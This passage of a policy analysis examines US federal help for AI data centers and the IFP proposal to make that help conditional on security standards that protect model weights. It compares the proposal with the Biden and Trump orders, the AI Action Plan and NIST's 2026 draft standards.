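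In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion toward restarting the Three Mile Island reactor whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. The loan supported data center power, but it went to a project that Datta and Fist had used as their example of low technical risk.

Datta also wanted Congress to keep the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. He warned in May 2025 that ending them could eliminate tens of gigawatts of planned generation. Congress kept some of them in the budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Wind and solar projects that start construction more than a year after that date can claim the main credits only if they are running by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects can qualify into the 2030s.

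### The Defense Production Act in 2026

The July order does not invoke the DPA. Trump did not turn to it for energy equipment until March 2026, almost eight months later, when he gave the Energy Department direct use of the Title I priority powers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. On April 20 he signed five determinations, the formal findings the government needs before it can spend money under Title III to expand production. They cover grid equipment, coal, natural gas, petroleum, and large-scale energy projects in general. The federation expected the general category to exclude wind and solar.

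Factories that make gas turbines and transformers could qualify for support, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects*. This support is close to the playbook's aim but is weak evidence of IFP's influence, because Biden had issued a similar determination on transformers in June 2022 and the Foundation for American Innovation had also recommended using both titles of the act for data centers.

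Most of the money has gone elsewhere. Congress had set aside $1 billion for the DPA in the July 2025 budget law, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the main commitments up to October:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California
- up to $50 million for transmission in Virginia and West Virginia
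- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York

Coal accounts for $500 million of a possible $592 million. None of these projects is a turbine or transformer factory. The transmission project should add about 290 megawatts of capacity, roughly 6 percent of what a Special Compute Zone would need.

The administration has also been preparing to use Title I. In August the Energy Department approved new internal rules for its rated orders, the *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026). In September Trump gave the Interior Department the same powers through *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). Interior then wrote its own procedures, the *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), and scheduled them for publication on December 4. The government is not known to have used a rated order to put a data center's turbines or transformers ahead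 of other customers' orders.

A separate program may also help manufacturers. On October 30 the Department of Energy offered over $230 million to expand domestic production of grid equipment, according to its *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026).

In August, Trump also moved to block some foreign-made equipment from the grid, which could worsen the shortage, at least for a while. Manufacturers wanted clearer rules, particularly for software and digital products whose country of origin is hard to establish (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). Attorneys quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* warned that compliance could make power projects more expensive and slower to build.

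## Security requirements in return for federal help

Datta and Fist did not want Washington to give away permits, turbines and loans. They wanted companies to pay with better security.

### Why companies would spend too little

Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and electricity, but running it takes far less. A thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, gets the result of the training run. IFP warns in its playbook that a hostile government with stolen weights could use the model after a "relatively modest investment".

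Two competing developers illustrate the market failure that Datta and Fist described. If one spends a tenth of its budget on security and the other spends that share on chips instead, the second will probably have the better model first. If a foreign government steals a model from either developer and uses it for cyberattacks, that developer loses part of its lead but does not pay for the damage to the public. If both had to meet the same security standard, neither would fall behind the other by meeting it.

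There is decent evidence that security was too weak. In a 2024 report that the playbook cites, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND concluded that stopping sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also found that new data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Competition may be only part of the reason. Datta and Fist noted that private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the best hackers, and a company cannot fix that just by spending more. They therefore wanted the government to help companies as well as set requirements.

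A president probably could not impose such standards on every private data center without Congress, and the playbook covers only what the executive branch could do. This may explain why Datta and Fist proposed a trade instead of a general rule. They pointed out that federal aid often comes with security conditions. Companies that received smart grid grants under a 2009 program had to carry out cybersecurity plans. Chipmakers that took money under the CHIPS and Science Act had to promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department could take the money back if they broke the terms. A faster permit is harder to take back than money once the company has built its data center.

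### Whether companies would accept

The playbook's security section does not estimate how much the federal help would be worth to a company or how much the security would cost. If the security measures added three months to a project and federal help saved only two, the company would open a month later than it would have alone and also have to pay for the security. If the help saved a year, the company would open nine months earlier and would probably accept the requirements. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that there was a "large financial premium" in opening six to twelve months sooner, so the gain from saving that much time could cover a lot of security spending.

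Companies have been building on a huge scale without accepting security requirements in return for federal help. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US economic output, on computing clusters in 2026. No government had created a Special Compute Zone, so none of this construction depended on one. That weakens Washington's bargaining position, but federal help still has value, because even a company with plenty of money can wait years for a turbine. The offer would probably appeal most to companies planning the largest clusters and least to those that already have land and power.

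Companies that decline federal help would not have to meet the standards, and some of them might hold models as valuable as those inside a zone. A developer could also train a model in a secure zone and then copy it to ordinary data centers closer to its customers. Datta and Fist wanted the requirements to cover a cluster's users as well as its builders and operators, but their list does not specify whether the protection would extend to copies of a model at other sites.

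In a partial answer, Fist told ChinaTalk that he expected developers to use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, so they could deal with possible misuse, speed up their own research, and make smaller versions that were cheaper to run. Fewer people and machines would have access to the model during that period, so it would be easier to protect. He accepted that thieves would probably get such models eventually, but thought a delay was still valuable because American developers could use the time to extend their lead and build better cyber defenses.

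Schneider thought China might turn from theft to sabotage if it were losing the race, for instance by attacking a data center's cooling water. Fist agreed that defense against sabotage had to be a large part of the investment. He mentioned research on cheap drone strikes but had no view on what protection against them would cost.

### The requirements and the government's help

The playbook lists seven standards and certification programs as a starting point. Most come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. IFP's March letter to the White House gives four of them as examples.

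| Standard | What it covers | In the March letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3 | Defense contractors' protection of sensitive information against state-backed hackers | Yes |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | Automated monitoring, and access only to what each user needs | No |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data | Yes |
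| Secure Software Development Framework | Fewer weaknesses in software as developers write it | No |
| AI supplement to that framework | Extra practices for powerful AI models | No |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Protection of sensitive but unclassified government information | Yes |
| FIPS 140-3 | Hardware that processes and protects sensitive data | Yes |

Datta and Fist said that these standards would not be enough to protect an AI data center from the best attackers. They wanted the government to help companies directly with the rest:

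- Intelligence officers would advise companies on theft and sabotage, and a joint working group would bring in industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.
- The Energy and Defense Departments would help design secure clusters, and the National Security Agency would look for flaws in the designs.
- A government team would attack working data centers with the most advanced known methods to find their weaknesses.
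- The FBI and other agencies would screen staff and watch for insider threats.
- Intelligence agencies would track and guard shipments and check equipment before it entered a data center.
- National laboratories and defense research agencies would work on better protection for AI chips, including against physical tampering.

A company could not easily buy much of this help, so it could make the trade more attractive. It would also give intelligence agencies an unusually close role in private companies, which some developers might see as a drawback.

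Schneider was most skeptical about the screening. He said America would need Chinese nationals in its AI labs to win, and that if the FBI ran counterintelligence checks on every new AI PhD from Berkeley, "we're just not going to have an AI ecosystem". He thought there was some middle ground. He then moved on to climate pledges, and neither Datta nor Fist replied.

In its March letter, IFP notes that most PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and asks for easier visas and green cards for AI talent. It also warns that foreign nationals have already stolen trade secrets from leading AI labs. IFP does not explain how the researchers it wants to recruit would pass the screening it wants to introduce. One possible compromise is to screen people according to what they can access, since many researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy its weights.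 But the playbook would screen everyone with access to "sensitive information" from a project that received help, which could include a large share of a lab's research staff.

### What Biden's order required

The January order attached security conditions to leases on federal land. Applicants had to describe their proposed security measures and the AI training they planned to do. When choosing the winners, the Defense and Energy Departments had to consider each applicant's security plans and its ability to carry them out.

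The text in the Federal Register told the two departments to put several duties into the leases or contracts, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed:

- Companies had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security that covered the site, its equipment and the model weights. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose these from the standards available.
- Data center owners or operators had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help it study and evaluate models for national security and other serious risks.
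- Companies had to report who was investing in the data centers and in the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- Data center owners or operators had to help the government assess the national security effects of their models regularly, and offer it the models for national security work on terms at least as good as the market's.

The evaluation duty was fairly light. The order set no test that a model had to pass and gave the institute no power to block a release.

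The Defense Department also had a year to issue rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites that included FedRAMP High standards and penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its own land. Trump revoked the order almost six months before that deadline.

Datta and Fist wrote that the order's security requirements were "not yet sufficient" to stop adversaries from stealing American AI technology. The order relied on existing standards, which they thought left gaps, and directed the AI Safety Institute to write new guidelines to improve on them. Its section on federal sites did not offer the test attacks by government teams, FBI background checks or guarded shipments that Datta and Fist had proposed.

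The gap between the two plans was narrower than their criticism implies. Both would have used FedRAMP High, and Fist himself described the order's requirements as "strong" on ChinaTalk. Biden's order went further by including a duty to cooperate on model evaluation and a check on investors, neither of which is in the playbook's security section. IFP's March letter asked for a stronger government team to evaluate models, but as a separate recommendation, not a condition of help with power or permits.

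### What Trump's order left out

Trump kept federal help for data centers but not the security conditions. His July order still mentions national security. A project can qualify for help because it "protects national security", but a company can also qualify by committing $500 million. Agencies must identify existing financial support that they can offer "consistent with the protection of national security". Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which mainly concern the safety of the base.

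None of these provisions sets a security standard that a company must meet to receive a permit, land or money. An agency could still add one to a loan or lease, but the order does not require it to. This is the largest difference between the July order and what Datta and Fist proposed. It also makes the trade they proposed harder to arrange later, because a company that can get faster permits without conditions has little reason to accept any.

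### The AI Action Plan's security items

The Action Plan, published the same day, has several items on security. Some concern critical infrastructure or AI systems in general, such as a proposed center for sharing information about AI threats. Three apply more directly to data centers and AI developers. One of these, in the plan's list of permitting actions, is a set of "security guardrails" to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure. According to the copy in AGORA, the domestic AI "computing stack" should use American products, and the power and telecommunications systems that support it should contain no adversary software or hardware. This overlaps with the playbook's supply chain checks but leaves out most of its other protections, and using American parts would not by itself stop an employee from stealing model weights.

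Another item calls for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) to work with developers to guard against hackers and insider threats. Datta and Fist wanted similar help from the government, but this item requires nothing of companies in return. The plan also moves away from conditions on chip factories. It directs the Commerce Department to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from projects with CHIPS funding, but does not define "extraneous", so some security requirements may remain.

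The plan's item on high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies comes closest to an IFP proposal. In its March letter, IFP had asked the Defense Department to build and run a pilot AI cluster at "Security Level 4". IFP described this level, the fourth of five on a RAND scale, as enough to defend against routine attacks by the most capable hackers. According to the letter, no AI training data center had reached it, though one probably could within a few years. Classified data centers have strict access controls but were not designed for AI's scale and speed, while AI data centers are designed mainly for performance. The pilot would have tested ways to combine strict security with high performance, for use in protecting other sensitive AI work.

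The Action Plan aims for resistance to "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a more demanding goal than that of IFP's pilot. It recommends new technical standards and wider use of classified computing, but it names no security level and doesn't tell the Defense Department to build a pilot. It also presents the standards as a way to protect government data, whereas IFP wanted to protect commercial models too.

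IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), sent a day before IFP's letter, is a closer match on standards. It asked the White House to have NIST write security standards for model weights at RAND's Levels 4 and 5, and to give developers classified information about threats. When the AI Action Plan came out, IAPS welcomed its item on high-security data centers.

Other groups made similar recommendations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) asked the administration to strengthen cloud security and protect top AI labs from foreign spies. In May, CNAS (2025), the think tank where Fist had been a fellow, urged the Energy Department to put security first when it chose sites. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommended government incentives for operators that adopted security measures, which is close to the playbook's basic idea.

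### Standards and lease terms by late 2026

NIST has done the most visible work since then. In July 2026 it held a two-day online workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, as part of its effort to develop the standards in the Action Plan. The agenda included a RAND standard for Security Level 3, an outside task force's proposal for Level 5, and a CAISI framework (NIST 2026), so several groups were drafting rules for different levels of protection at the same time.

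Four days after the workshop, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until September 25. The draft compares AI data centers with older supercomputing centers, including their hardware, software and storage, and looks for threats that existing security measures do not address. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley described the draft as carrying out the Action Plan's call for standards and noted that it proposes basic security recommendations.

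Datta and Fist had asked NIST for a narrower study of the gaps in hardware standards. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) had argued that operators lacked a consistent set of controls for AI clusters, and had suggested adapting NIST's general security catalog for those clusters. There is no known final version of the NIST draft. A final version would not by itself bind private companies, but an agency could make compliance a condition of a lease or loan.

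Better designs could also lower the cost of security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) described a data center that companies could build "today with proven technologies" to run finished models. The design would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use devices that let data flow in only one direction. It would not solve the harder problem of protecting a large training cluster, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

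The Energy Department (DOE) has put some security terms in its offers of land. By the end of October 2025 it had asked for proposals for all four of its chosen sites, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. DOE's Oak Ridge solicitation (2025) has sections on a ban on "entities of concern", the disclosure of foreign connections, and a review of risks to research, technology and economic security. These terms resemble the investor checks in Biden's order more than the playbook's standards for protecting model weights. They are unlikely to bind anyone at Oak Ridge, because the department later decided not to accept the proposals there. No leases are known at the other three sites, so it is unclear what security their developers will have to provide.
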